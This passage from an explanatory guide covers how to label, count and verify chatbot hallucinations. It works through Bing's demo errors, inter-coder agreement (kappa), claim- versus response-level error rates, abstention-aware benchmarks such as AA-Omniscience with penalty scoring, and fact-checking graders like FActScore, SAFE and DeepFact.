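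Brereton suggested that Bing took its forecasts for operating margin and earnings from another document or made them up. They resemble Gap's older forecasts. In May 2021, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for fiscal 2021, the same range that Bing gave for 2022. A quarter later, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast a reported operating margin of about 7.0% for fiscal 2021. By then it had raised its earnings forecast, so neither release contains both of Bing's numbers. Gap Inc. (2022) initially forecast adjusted earnings of $1.85 to $2.05 per share for fiscal 2022.

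Bing may have reproduced old figures from its training text or a search result, or the match may be a coincidence. A coder can see that the figures are absent from the release but not where they came from, so "absent from source" is a better label than "invented."

Microsoft's presenter next asked Bing to compare Gap with the clothing company Lululemon in a table. The paper counts three of six figures as wrong for each company. For example, Lululemon's gross margin appeared as 58.7% instead of 55.9%. Brereton also marks Gap's inventory figure as wrong, which would make four for Gap. A list of every figure with its correct value would have shown this disagreement.

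Another disagreement arose because the two analyses checked different claims. Bing had recommended places to go out in Mexico City, and Brereton praised its entry for Guadalajara de Noche as the first that seemed accurate. The paper checked the opening hours and found them wrong. Bing gave 8:00 pm to 3:00 am, while Tripadvisor listed 5:30 pm to 12:30 or 1:30 am. Brereton was judging the description, so both analyses could be right.

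Some of the complaints are about omissions. Bing described El Almacén as rustic and charming without mentioning that it is one of the city's oldest gay bars, and it left scissors and several other items out of a list of craft materials. Omissions can mislead, but they aren't false statements, so a catalogue of hallucinations should either exclude them or give them their own label.

### Separate labels for separate questions

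Suppose a catalogue has a single list of categories: finance, wrong number, contradicts source and harmful. Bing's 5.9% figure fits the first three, and also the fourth if an investor acted on it. One coder may correctly file it under "finance" and another, also correctly, under "wrong number." The number of finance errors then depends on who did the coding.

It is better to give each record four separate labels.

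- **Type** is how the claim relates to its source. The three Bing types are a good start, with additions for claims that repeat a wrong source and for answers that contradict themselves.
- **Topic** is the subject, such as finance, health or travel.
- **Severity** is the worst that could plausibly happen to someone who relied on the claim. It differs from the harm field in the record, which covers only harm that occurred.
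- **Checkability** is how hard it would be for a stranger to settle the claim from public material.

The table labels three claims from the demonstration in this way.

| Claim | Type | Topic | Severity | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vacuum has a 16-foot cord | Conflicts or absent, depending on the HGTV article | Shopping | Low: the user might pass over a suitable product | Medium: two products share the name |
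| Gap's adjusted operating margin was 5.9% | Conflicts with source | Finance | High: an investor could lose money | Easy: Gap's release gives the figure |
| Primer Nivel Night Club is popular with young people | Cannot tell | Travel | Low: a wasted evening | Hard: Brereton found one review from 2014 and none after 2016 |

Readers can then combine the labels, for example to find all finance errors that conflict with their source. Checkability can also reveal a bias in the catalogue. If nearly every record is easy to check, contributors have probably overlooked harder ones, so we can't conclude from the catalogue that such errors are rare.

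OpenAI's categories could form a fifth label for people with access to the model's reasoning and tool record. Everyone else should leave it blank, because guessing the reasoning from the answer would mix speculation with observations.

Coders tend to disagree most about severity, because "serious" means different things to different people. It helps to define each level by its consequences, such as "low" for inconvenience, "medium" for a small loss of money and "high" for a large loss or a risk to health. The coder should assume an ordinary user who believes the answer, rather than the most careless one.

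### Measuring agreement between coders

To test a scheme, two coders label the same records without discussing them. Their independence matters because people can agree simply by relying on the same source. Willison and Vice both relied on Brereton for the claim that the vacuum had no cord, so the three accounts are not three separate checks. It also helps if at least one coder did not design the scheme, since the designer knows unwritten rules that other people won't know.

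The simplest measure is the share of records on which the coders agree, but this can look high by luck. If nearly all answers are true, two coders who mark answers "true" almost automatically will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each coder used the labels as often as they did but assigned them at random:

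kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders judge whether 100 answers are false.

| | Second coder: false | Second coder: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: false** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **First coder: true** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

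The coders agree on 20 + 65 = 85 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The first coder marks 30% of answers false and the second 25%, so by chance both would mark the same answer false 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and true 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, which means the coders achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement over chance.

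Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose the coders disagree on the same 15 answers, but now agree that only 2 answers are false and 83 are true. They still agree on 85%, but chance agreement rises to about 0.83 and kappa falls to 0.13. The low kappa is fair, because they agreed on only 2 of the 17 answers that at least one of them marked false. A report should include the full table as well as kappa, because readers can't reconstruct the disagreements from one number.

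Ren and colleagues had three annotators, so they used Fleiss's kappa, which works for more than two coders and estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels combined. (For the two coders above, it gives 0.624, almost the same as Cohen's kappa.) The annotators had studied computer-related subjects, knew the field and were trained for the task. They independently labeled whether each answer in the same 200 conversations contained a hallucination, with a kappa of 0.591.

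On a widely used but arbitrary scale, 0.591 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.625 as "substantial." The difference means little, because with only 100 answers the 95% range around 0.625 runs from about 0.45 to 0.80. Ren and colleagues also report an average F1 score of 0.738 between pairs of annotators. For two annotators, F1 is twice the number of answers that both marked false, divided by the sum of the numbers that each marked false. In the worked example, that is 40 / 55, or 0.727, so the example shows a realistic level of agreement between trained annotators on real conversations.

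The agreement score of 0.591 covers only the yes-or-no judgment. Ren and colleagues do not report agreement on whether an error was input-, context- or fact-conflicting, though that choice also seems difficult because the examples overlap. One annotator labeled the second 200 conversations alone, so there is no measure of agreement for that half.

They did test whether six open AI models could choose the type for answers that the annotators had already judged to be hallucinations. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the three types and weighted by how common each was, ranged from 17% to about 70%. The best model correctly identified none of the context-conflicting errors, though the collection had only nine. These scores treat the human labels as correct. Without a figure for human agreement on types, readers cannot tell how many of the models' mistakes were cases on which people would also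 have disagreed.

Low agreement between two coders means that at least one of them is often wrong or that the definitions allow more than one answer. Coders who agree can still be wrong if they share a misconception.

### Revising a scheme when agreement is low

The first step is to sort the coders' disagreements by the pair of labels involved. If most are between "conflicts with source" and "absent from source," these labels need a clearer rule to separate them, such as the one about another value for the same quantity. If the disagreements are spread evenly across the pairs, the coders may need more training, or the records may lack information.

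The direction of the disagreements can also show whether one coder is stricter. In the worked example, the first coder alone marked 10 answers false and the second alone marked 5. If that pattern continued over more answers, the first coder would appear to be stricter, perhaps counting rounded numbers or outdated facts as errors. The coders should review these disagreements together and write down a rule for each kind.

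Two coders who interpret the labels the same way may still disagree when they judge a whole answer, because they may notice different claims in it. Brereton and the 2023 paper, for example, discuss different claims in the answer about Mexico City nightclubs. Splitting each answer into separate claims before anyone assigns labels removes this problem.

If two labels are still hard to tell apart after their definitions are rewritten, it is usually best to merge them. For example, a catalogue can combine "conflicts with source" and "absent from source" into "not supported by source" with little loss, and keep the details in a free-text note. A label that depends on hidden information, such as the model's reasoning, should be dropped unless the coders can get that information.

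The coders should then test the revised scheme on new records, because they will remember their discussion of the old ones. They should calculate kappa before they settle any disagreements. Ren and colleagues let the lead annotator decide disputed cases, which is a reasonable way to produce the final labels but does not make the original judgments more consistent. Once agreement is acceptable, someone has to relabel the older records under the new rules. Otherwise, a change in the number of errors of one type may only reflect a change in how that type is defined.

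## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

One set of labeled answers can yield very different error rates, depending on what a researcher counts and what they divide by. For example, *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. In 30 simulated conversations with the best version, hallucinations made up about 4% of the text but appeared in 47% of the conversations.

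### Claims, answers and conversations

Three common rates differ in the size of the unit they count:

- claim-level rate = false claims / all claims checked
- response-level rate = answers with at least one false claim / all answers checked
- conversation-level rate = conversations with at least one false claim / all conversations checked

Suppose every answer contains eight claims, and each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are true is 0.98^8, or 0.851, so 14.9% of answers contain an error. A conversation with five such answers contains 40 claims, and at the same claim-level rate, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%.

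Real errors are rarely independent. If a chatbot confuses two people who share a name, most of its biography may be false. With eight claims per answer and a 2% claim-level error rate, the share of answers containing an error can range from 2%, if every claim in those answers is false, to 8 × 2% = 16%, if no answer contains more than one error. Converting a claim-level rate into a response-level rate therefore requires the original data. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the 16% maximum.

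The response-level rate also depends on how much the chatbot writes. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 4% of two-claim answers contain an error, compared with 33% of 20-claim answers. Comparing chatbots by this rate therefore favors the ones that write less. Padding, on the other hand, lowers the claim-level rate. If a chatbot adds eight obviously true claims to each eight-claim answer, its claim-level rate halves although it makes just as many errors.

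The simplest remedy is to report both rates along with the average number of claims per answer. A tester can also ask only questions that need a short answer in a fixed form. Some tests instead adjust the score for length, as the AI testing company Artificial Analysis does for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that AI graders also tend to favor longer answers, even when those answers contain errors.

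A researcher must also choose between pooling all the claims and averaging the answers' error rates. Suppose one answer has two claims, one of them false, and another has 18 claims, all true. Pooling gives 1 / 20, or 5%. Averaging gives (50% + 0%) / 2, or 25%, because the short answer counts as much as the long one.

This choice affects the results in *HalluDetect*. The table shows all five versions of the legal chatbot. Anaokar and colleagues count content as a hallucination if the input or context does not support it, so some of the statements they counted may be true.

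| Version | Hallucinations per reply, pooled | Hallucinations per reply, averaged by conversation | Share of text | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.82 | 0.79 | 6.2% | 60% |
| Stricter instructions | 0.77 | 0.89 | 6.0% | 63% |
| With an editing step | 0.45 | 0.47 | 4.4% | 57% |
| With a fact-checking step | 0.59 | 0.59 | 4.1% | 50% |
| Several cooperating agents | 0.42 | 0.43 | 3.9% | 47% |

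The version with several agents had the lowest hallucination rates on every measure. It also produced the longest conversations, so it did not get those rates by writing less. The editing step came second on hallucinations per reply, but the fact-checking step came second on false text and affected conversations. Stricter instructions helped slightly if one pools the replies but hurt if one averages by conversation.

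These differences are small, since 57% and 50% of 30 conversations are 17 and 15. An automated detector produced the counts, and when people checked its flags on other conversations, they confirmed only a little over half.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Many tests avoid splitting answers into claims by asking questions with one short answer. The grader then marks each response right, wrong or abstained, and the number of wrong answers has three possible denominators:

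- share of all questions = wrong / (right + wrong + abstained)
- share of attempted questions = wrong / (right + wrong)
- share of questions not answered correctly = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

Anthropic reports results of this kind in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes its tests of the model. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Sonnet 5 was right on 46.9% of questions, abstained on 26.6% and was wrong on 26.5%. For Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, the card gives the shares of wrong answers and abstentions, which leave 73.4% right.

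| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Abstained | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 26.5 / 73.4 = 36.1% | 20.9 / 94.3 = 22.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 26.5 / 53.1 = 49.9% | 20.9 / 26.6 = 78.6% |

Sonnet 5 gives a wrong answer to 26.5% of the questions on this test. Of the questions it attempts, it gets 36.1% wrong. Of the questions it fails to answer correctly, it answers about half wrongly and abstains on the rest.

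Mythos 5 does better on the first two rates and much worse on the third. It answers more questions correctly, but it rarely abstains on the rest. The third rate therefore compares the two models on different sets of questions. Anthropic calls the share of all questions answered incorrectly the most direct measure of factual hallucination, which seems right for a user who wants to know how often they will be misinformed.

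The third rate can also rise when a model becomes more knowledgeable and makes no new errors. Suppose a new version of Sonnet 5 correctly answered every question on which the old one abstained and made the same mistakes as before. Its wrong answers would still be 26.5% of all questions, but they would now be 100% of the questions it did not answer correctly, double the old rate.

### AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate

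AA-Omniscience uses the third denominator for its "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed the ambiguous and easy ones. The models cannot search the web. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

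Another AI model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. From these counts, Jackson and colleagues calculate:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)
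- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The index, which Artificial Analysis also calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. It is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Scores have since risen a lot. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Other models have the lowest hallucination rates: 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon (medium setting) and Gemini 4 Argon (high setting), and 8% for LFM3-1.7B.

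Fable 5.2's figures imply that it answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%, though rounding could move this by several points. The most accurate model in the ranking therefore has a hallucination rate more than ten times Gemini 4 Carbon's, but a user who asked it these questions would get a wrong answer only about one time in eight.

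A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters according to its name, so it probably achieves its rate by declining most questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku was a clearer case at launch. Its hallucination rate was among the lower ones, at 26%, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly. It was wrong on 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions, which is more than it got right.

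A model can also become more accurate while hallucinating more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured until then, 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, more than Fable 5, and the extra attempts added as many wrong answers as right ones. Wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so the net score did not change. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1. It abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

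Partially correct answers complicate the comparison. They make up about 2.4% of Fable 5.1's results, judging by the share of attempts counted as neither right nor wrong. The paper's formula includes them in the denominator but not the numerator. The launch announcement from Artificial Analysis (2025) described the rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers and abstentions, which would put Fable 5.1 at about 78% rather than 72.6%.

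Journalists can easily get the denominator wrong. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions, which fits the article's net score of 13. Anyone who quotes a rate, including OpenAI's estimates from production traffic, should state its denominator in the same sentence.

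### Rewarding abstention

Developers can usually reduce wrong answers by making a model abstain more often, but it will then also withhold some correct answers. Whether this change looks like progress depends on how answers are scored. The usual right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, as in the earlier birthday example. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

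They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score is q − (1 − q) × L for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has the higher expected score only when q is greater than L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the tester sets the penalty at t / (1 − t).

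Take a threshold of 75%, which gives a penalty of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A model that is 90% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Thresholds of 50% and 90% give penalties of 1 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this appears to be a slip.)

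The size of the penalty can determine which model scores higher. The table shows the September scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under three penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 because it answers more questions. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 scores higher, though both would have done better by abstaining on every question. This second comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt did not mention that penalty and so gave the models no reason to abstain so often.

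In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt states the scoring, which they call an open rubric. They put the 4,326 factual questions of OpenAI's SimpleQA test to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent.

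Without a stated rubric, this method reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the method improved the score for every model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The result at 0 is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the method for that case, so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method because they still answered too many questions, even though the prompt included the scoring rule.

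The *Nature* paper also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. With open rubrics, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. Evidently, it had abstained on some questions that it could answer correctly when the prompt told it to guess.

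*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that set penalties as high as 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

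### Objections to penalizing guesses

A chatbot that abstains often may be unpleasant to use. Willison quoted Mikhail Parakhin, who led Bing at Microsoft, as saying: "You can clamp down on hallucinations—and it is super-boring." Parakhin said such a chatbot answers "I don't know" all the time or only reads out the search results, which are sometimes wrong too. He equated hallucination with creativity and thought the real fault was that Bing sounded too confident when its answers were uncertain.

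Parakhin was right that abstention has a drawback, and a developer who tracks only wrong answers will miss it. But in that remark he treated creativity and factual error as a single setting. A user can want an inventive poem and a cautious answer about opening hours from the same chatbot, and the case for penalties applies only to factual answers.

Penalizing wrong answers also assumes that they are guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that they can instead be common human misconceptions that models repeat. If a model assigns a misconception a 95% probability, even a penalty of 9 gives it no reason to abstain. The answer key may also omit a valid answer. With a penalty of 9, marking that answer wrong turns +1 into −9, a loss equal to the credit for ten right answers.

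No single penalty suits every question. The *Nature* paper notes that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for an elevator, and that the net score's penalty of 1, which encourages guessing above 50% confidence, is not appropriate everywhere. Sometimes a guess is harmless. A programmer can run doubtful code and quickly find out whether it works, and someone trying to remember a film title will often recognize it in a list of guesses.

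Scores with penalties can also overrate a useless model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 on their index and ranked fourth of 36 at launch. No real model abstained nearly that often, as the lowest attempt rate was 42%, and a score of 0 is now far below the leaders. Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index has a similar weakness because it gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%, so a model that always abstained would still get a third of the points available from this test.

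Finally, real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers or ask the chatbot to answer only if it is confident. A model that abstains properly under such instructions may guess freely without them. Results from AA-Omniscience or an open rubric could therefore make a chatbot look more cautious than it is in ordinary use.

These are mostly objections to relying on one fixed penalty. A tester can avoid much of the problem by publishing the number of correct, partially correct and wrong answers, along with the number of abstentions. Readers can then apply whatever penalty fits their use, as in the table for the two Fable models.

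### Severity

All the rates so far count a wrong paint color the same as a wrong drug dose. A severity-weighted rate is the sum of the false claims, each weighted by its severity, divided by the number of answers.

Suppose that in 100 answers each, one chatbot makes ten minor errors and another makes two serious ones that could cost the user a lot of money. If a serious error counts ten times as much as a minor one, the first chatbot scores 10 / 100 = 0.10 and the second 20 / 100 = 0.20. If a serious error counts only three times as much, the second scores 0.06 and looks better. The weights are a value judgment, so the tester should fix them before seeing the results and publish the number of errors at each severity level.

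A cut-off is a cruder alternative, because it gives every error a weight of either 0 or 1. The detector in *HalluDetect* scores each suspected hallucination from 1 to 5 and discards those below 4. In one conversation it gave unsupported phone numbers for a consumer commission a 5 and the sentence "Feel free to ask..." a 1. It was reasonable to discard the second, since a polite offer makes no factual claim and so can't be even a minor error. But a scale that mixes the seriousness of an error with doubt about whether there is one makes the resulting rate hard to interpret. It's better to decide first whether a claim is false and then how much harm it could do.

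Some professional work calls for a strict rule. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal tasks with Harvey, a legal AI company, in which any material hallucination in a document reduces the score for that task to zero. This rule essentially measures a response-level rate that ignores trivial errors. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations were a main factor when legal experts chose between two otherwise thorough documents.

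### Hedged and partly correct answers

Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple, because a model can also express doubt, leave out details or ask a question. If a chatbot says that someone was "probably" born in March and the birthday is in May, the statement is false, but the chatbot did not quite present it as fact. If the birthday is in autumn, "sometime in autumn" is a true and useful answer, even though it does not give the date.

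It is best to record hedged errors separately and report the rate with and without them. If 12 of 100 answers contain a false claim, and in four of them the only false claim is hedged, the response-level rate is 12% with hedged errors and 8% without. An error should count as hedged only if the hedge applies to that particular claim. A notice under every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes does not help the user identify which claims are false, so it should not count as a hedge.

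If hedged errors were left out, a chatbot could have no errors counted against it just by adding "probably" to each sentence, so the tester can check how often hedged claims are true. If 95% of the "probably" claims and 95% of the unhedged claims are true, the word gives the user no information.

Human graders may also mark a chatbot down for hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to uncertain ones. If so, training on those ratings would discourage the more tentative tone that Parakhin wanted.

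When a chatbot answers one part of a question confidently and abstains on another, the grader should split the answer into claims and judge each one separately. If the test allows only one mark per answer, a "partially correct" category is useful, but the report has to state whether those answers are counted in the numerator, the denominator or neither.

### Matching the rate to the decision

| Rate | Decision it serves | Main caution |
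|---|---|---|
| Claim-level | Whether a new version writes fewer false statements | Padding with easy truths lowers it |
| Response-level | Whether to use answers without checking them | It rises with answer length |
| Conversation-level | Whether to offer a chatbot for long consultations, such as legal advice | It rises with conversation length |
| Wrong answers / all questions | Which chatbot will misinform its users least often | Abstaining on everything gives a perfect 0% |
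| Wrong answers / attempted questions | How far to trust an answer that the chatbot has given | It does not show how often the chatbot abstains |
| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | Whether a model needs more training to admit ignorance | It can rise when a model learns more facts |
| Score with a penalty for wrong answers | Whether to choose a bolder or a more cautious model | The size of the penalty can change the ranking |
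| Severity-weighted | Whether a chatbot is safe enough for health or finance | The weights are a value judgment |

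## Deciding whether an answer is false

To measure an error rate, someone has to decide which answers are false. The grader splits each answer into claims, drops those that nobody can check, looks for evidence on the rest, and labels each of these true, false or undetermined. If several people grade the same claims, they then have to settle any disagreements.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

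Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) followed these steps to build a Japanese test set in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates are not current, but the procedure is worth copying.

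Each claim split from an answer has to make sense on its own. "It opened in 1932 and is still the tallest" becomes two claims, and the splitter has to replace "it" with the name of the building and add what it is taller than. Niwa and colleagues used a small language model to split answers and got an average of 11.3 claims per answer. Automatic splitting is not very consistent. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran a claim checker called VeriScore twice on the same answers, and the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

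Some claims, such as opinions, are neither true nor false. Niwa and colleagues dropped a claim for this reason only if all three of their annotators agreed, which removed 175 of the 1,913 claims.

For evidence, they drew up a list of 1,397 approved web domains before searching, including those of government bodies, universities, companies and news organizations. For each claim, all the annotators received the same pages, up to ten, and recorded the passage that decided their label. The list left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might contain a ready-made verdict and make the test too easy for automated checkers. Someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot was right can use such articles.

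The evidence supported 929 claims, contradicted 250 and left the other 559 undetermined. The error rate is 14% if undetermined claims count as acceptable, 21% if they are left out and 47% if they count as errors. A report should give all three counts and should not call undetermined claims false, because a claim can be true even if none of ten web pages mentions it.

When annotators disagreed, a label backed by evidence took priority over "undetermined," and a majority vote decided between true and false. These rules settled 98% of cases, and two more people discussed the rest. Giving priority to evidence makes sense because one annotator may find a passage the others overlooked, but it lets one person's misreading override two colleagues' judgments. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer.

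### Hard cases

A grader should judge a claim by the facts on the date of the conversation, unless the claim itself gives another date. If a chatbot correctly names a company's chief executive in March and that person resigns in April, a grader working in May should still mark the claim true. This comes up often, since the answers to 46% of Niwa and colleagues' questions could change over time.

Sources can also conflict. Suppose a museum's website gives its closing time as 5 pm and a travel guide gives 6 pm. The grader should decide which source is more reliable before checking which one matches the chatbot's answer, and choose "undetermined" if neither is clearly better. *CAAFC* (2026) similarly had its annotators choose the stronger of two pieces of evidence and then judge the claim from that piece alone. The annotators' majority labels agreed closely with language models' labels (kappa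 of 0.95), but the comparison used labels on which the models were unanimous, and those cases were probably easier.

If a true claim has a citation that does not support it, the grader should record "true" and "not supported by the citation" as separate labels. Support can also be partial, as when a source says that some patients improved and the chatbot says that most did. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted as supported, and attributes this to the model's stricter standard for overstatement. The grading instructions should therefore include one overstated claim that fails and one that passes.

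Splitting an answer into claims can hide a misleading omission. A biography might correctly state that a politician was charged with fraud but leave out the acquittal. Every claim is true, yet most readers will form a false belief. The grader can record the omission along with the false conclusion an ordinary reader would draw.

Opinions often contain factual claims. "Sydney, the capital of Australia, has the world's best beaches" combines an opinion that nobody can check with a false claim about the capital. Claims about fiction can also be false, and a chatbot's account of a published novel's plot can be checked against the novel.

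Even specialists may disagree about whether a claim is fact or opinion. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), pairs of annotators with degrees in the relevant field judged which claims were worth checking and which of those were factual. For the arts and humanities, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.17 on the first question and 0.06 on the second.

### FActScore, SAFE and graders with web access

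FEVER, a 2018 test set for automated fact-checking, used claims that its annotators had written. Min et al. (2023), in *FActScore*, instead checked claims taken from language models' own answers. Their score is the percentage of an answer's "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each) that a chosen source supports. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies checked against Wikipedia. Because human checking was expensive, Min et al. also built an automated version whose estimates came within 2% of the human ones. They ran it on 6,500 answers from 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

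The score covers only what an answer contains, so a model can raise it by writing less or abstaining more, as *FActScore* warns. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three further assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts are equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for simple biographies but not for many of the hard cases above.

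SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague references, and drops irrelevant claims. It then runs several searches for each remaining claim and judges it from the short extracts in the results. VeriScore, from the same year, argues that SAFE's relevance step discards many checkable claims. It instead extracts only claims that it can verify.

Both tools have trouble telling a false claim from one for which the search found no support. Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The results also depend on the source. When the team checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers.

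*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on graders with web access, which it tested on 621 claims from long research reports written by AI. Its own checker, DeepFact-Eval, plans several searches, summarizes whole documents, asks follow-up questions about each one, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. The table shows five of the results. The figures for unsupported claims, which include false ones, are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

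| Grader | Accuracy | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 53% | 77% | 37% |
| SAFE | 56% | 80% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 22% | 99% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | 80% | 92% |

SAFE and VeriScore flagged most of the bad claims, but they also rejected more than half of the good ones. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool, accepted almost every claim. DeepFact-Eval was much better than all three, but it cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. The test may favor it, because experts had revised the labels after reading arguments from earlier checkers, including DeepFact-Eval. That effect is probably small, since on claims with known answers, a wrong argument changed an expert's correct label in only 2.8% of cases.

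A single expert's label is not enough to settle a difficult technical claim. Experts who held or were working toward doctorates checked reports on their own subjects, in which the researchers had hidden claims with known answers. Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing the automated checkers' evidence, they judged 90.9% correctly. The first figure would probably be higher on ordinary claims, because most of the hidden claims contained a deliberate, subtle error.

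Grading is much easier when the grader has a correct answer to compare with. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 400 short answers. Kappa was 0.95 between the two people, and 0.97 and 0.93 between the model and each of them.

### Language models without search

The cheapest grader is a language model that receives only the question and the answer. Ren and colleagues tested six open models this way on AuthenHallu, a dataset of 800 real chatbot answers, of which people had marked 251 (31.4%) as hallucinations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

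| Model | Hallucinations caught | Flags that were right | F1 | Sound answers wrongly flagged | Rate the model would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.9% | 62.0% | 38.5% | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 56.9% | 50.8% | 15.8% | 25.3% |
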